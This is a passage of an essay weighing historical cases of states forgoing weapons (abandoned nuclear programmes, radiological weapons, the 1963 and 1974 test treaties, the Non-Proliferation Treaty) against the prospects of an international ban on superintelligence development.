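States have sometimes forgone powerful weapons despite competing with one another, so Vinge's claim that competition defeats every prohibition is too strong. They have considered or begun between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped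 on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

Such cases may be more common than they seem, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few traces. But they don't all show restraint. Governments gave up some projects because they were too expensive, unlikely to work or no better than existing weapons, and historians often cannot separate these reasons from fear of the consequences.

Nuclear testing is an example of displacement. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground. The treaty still reduced one of the harms, because underground tests released far less radioactive material into the atmosphere. In 1974 the two countries agreed to restrict underground tests as well, limiting each to 150 kilotons.

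The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similarly mixed record. Scher and colleagues note that it probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and North Korea left. The treaty could partly succeed despite a few failures, but they believe a ban on superintelligence could not, because a single case anywhere could be catastrophic.

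The technologies that people held back also tended to offer little profit before they were finished, as with a ten-gigaton bomb, which nobody would buy half-built. AI earns money at every stage of development, and the same chips and methods are also used in harmless products, so companies have a reason to resist a ban from the start and to look for a legal way to continue.
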